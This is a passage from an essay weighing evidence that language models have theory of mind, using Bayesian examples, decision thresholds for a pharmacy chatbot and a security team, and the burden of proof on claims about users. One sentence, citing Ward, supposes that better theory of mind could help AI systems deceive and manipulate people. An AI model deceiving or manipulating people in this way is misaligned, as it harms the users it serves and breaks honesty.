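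The example also shows that much of the argument about parity is about f, the chance of passing without theory of mind, rather than about priors. Ullman can say that f is 0.1 for four-year-olds and 0.6 for language models. With the same prior for both, a pass would then be strong evidence about a child and weak evidence about a model. Kosinski tried to reduce f for models by using true-belief stories. When he revised the tasks and added these stories, one GPT-3.5 model's score fell from 90% to 20%, while GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%. In August 2026, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues tried another way to reduce f in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They checked whether models' moves in simple games fitted a strategy of anticipating the opponent better than one of repeating whatever had been rewarded.

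The weight of a failure also depends on how often systems with theory of mind fail the test. Ullman thinks one revealing failure should outweigh many successes, which is right if such systems almost never fail. Suppose they fail 10% of the time and systems without theory of mind fail 90% of the time. A failure then lowers the undecided person's probability that a system has theory of mind from 0.5 to 0.1. But people failed about half of the altered stories that Strachan and colleagues gave them. If systems with theory of mind also fail half the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 0.36.

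### Which mistake costs more

Courts presume innocence largely because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. We could choose a default about AI the same way, by asking which mistake does more harm.

Suppose that acting as if a model has theory of mind costs A if it doesn't, and acting as if it has none costs B if it does. With a probability p that it has theory of mind, acting as if it does is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

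p > A / (A + B)

A pharmacy might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions unsupervised, and to notice when a patient doesn't know that their dose has changed. If wrongly relying on the chatbot is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to, the pharmacy should rely on it only if p is above 0.9. A security team has more reason to worry about underestimating AI systems, since better theory of mind could, as Ward points out, help them deceive and manipulate people. If being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as taking needless precautions, the team should take precautions whenever p is above 0.1.

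After the easy test, the sceptic's probability was 0.14 and the undecided person's was 0.60. Both are between 0.1 and 0.9, so the two should agree that the pharmacy shouldn't rely on the chatbot and that the security team should take precautions. Their different priors would matter only for a decision with a threshold between 0.14 and 0.60. The pharmacy needs to know whether the chatbot notices confused patients, so it would do better to test that directly.

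Some consequences of a mistake about theory of mind in AI are moral. Ward treats theory of mind as one of three conditions for being a person, along with agency and self-awareness, and suggests that if AI systems were persons, it might be wrong to try to control them. Ward finds the evidence on whether current systems meet these conditions "surprisingly inconclusive". A mistake about theory of mind alone would matter less morally, because a system could have theory of mind and still not be a person.

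The main objection to choosing a default assumption by the consequences of being wrong is that this can justify acting on the assumption but not believing it. A security team's precautions against deception by a model are not evidence that the model can deceive anyone. The consequences also differ between users, so this approach can't produce a single default for everyone.

### What the claim about users has to prove

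Someone who claims that people need theory of mind to use language models well doesn't have to prove that the models have minds. Attributing beliefs to a chatbot counts as using theory of mind whether or not the chatbot has those beliefs.

People who claim that using a language model well requires theory of mind bear a burden of proof about users. They have to show that people who write good prompts represent what the model has, lacks or is likely to misread, and that a checklist or a habit would not have worked as well. A good prompt alone is an easy test in the sense of the Bayesian example, because people who never think about the model can often write one too. In the proposed trial of perspective-taking against a checklist, the null hypothesis would be that the two groups do equally well, and neither group's result would depend on whether the chatbot had beliefs.

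Anyone who claims that skilled users do well because the model really has beliefs, which they read correctly, would need evidence about the model as well as its users. They would also have to explain why people can predict what a character in a novel will do, though the character has no real beliefs. If sceptics proved that no chatbot has beliefs, they would refute this explanation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that users need not consider what information a chatbot has. The charity worker would still have to work out that the chatbot has no record of Tuesday's agreement.
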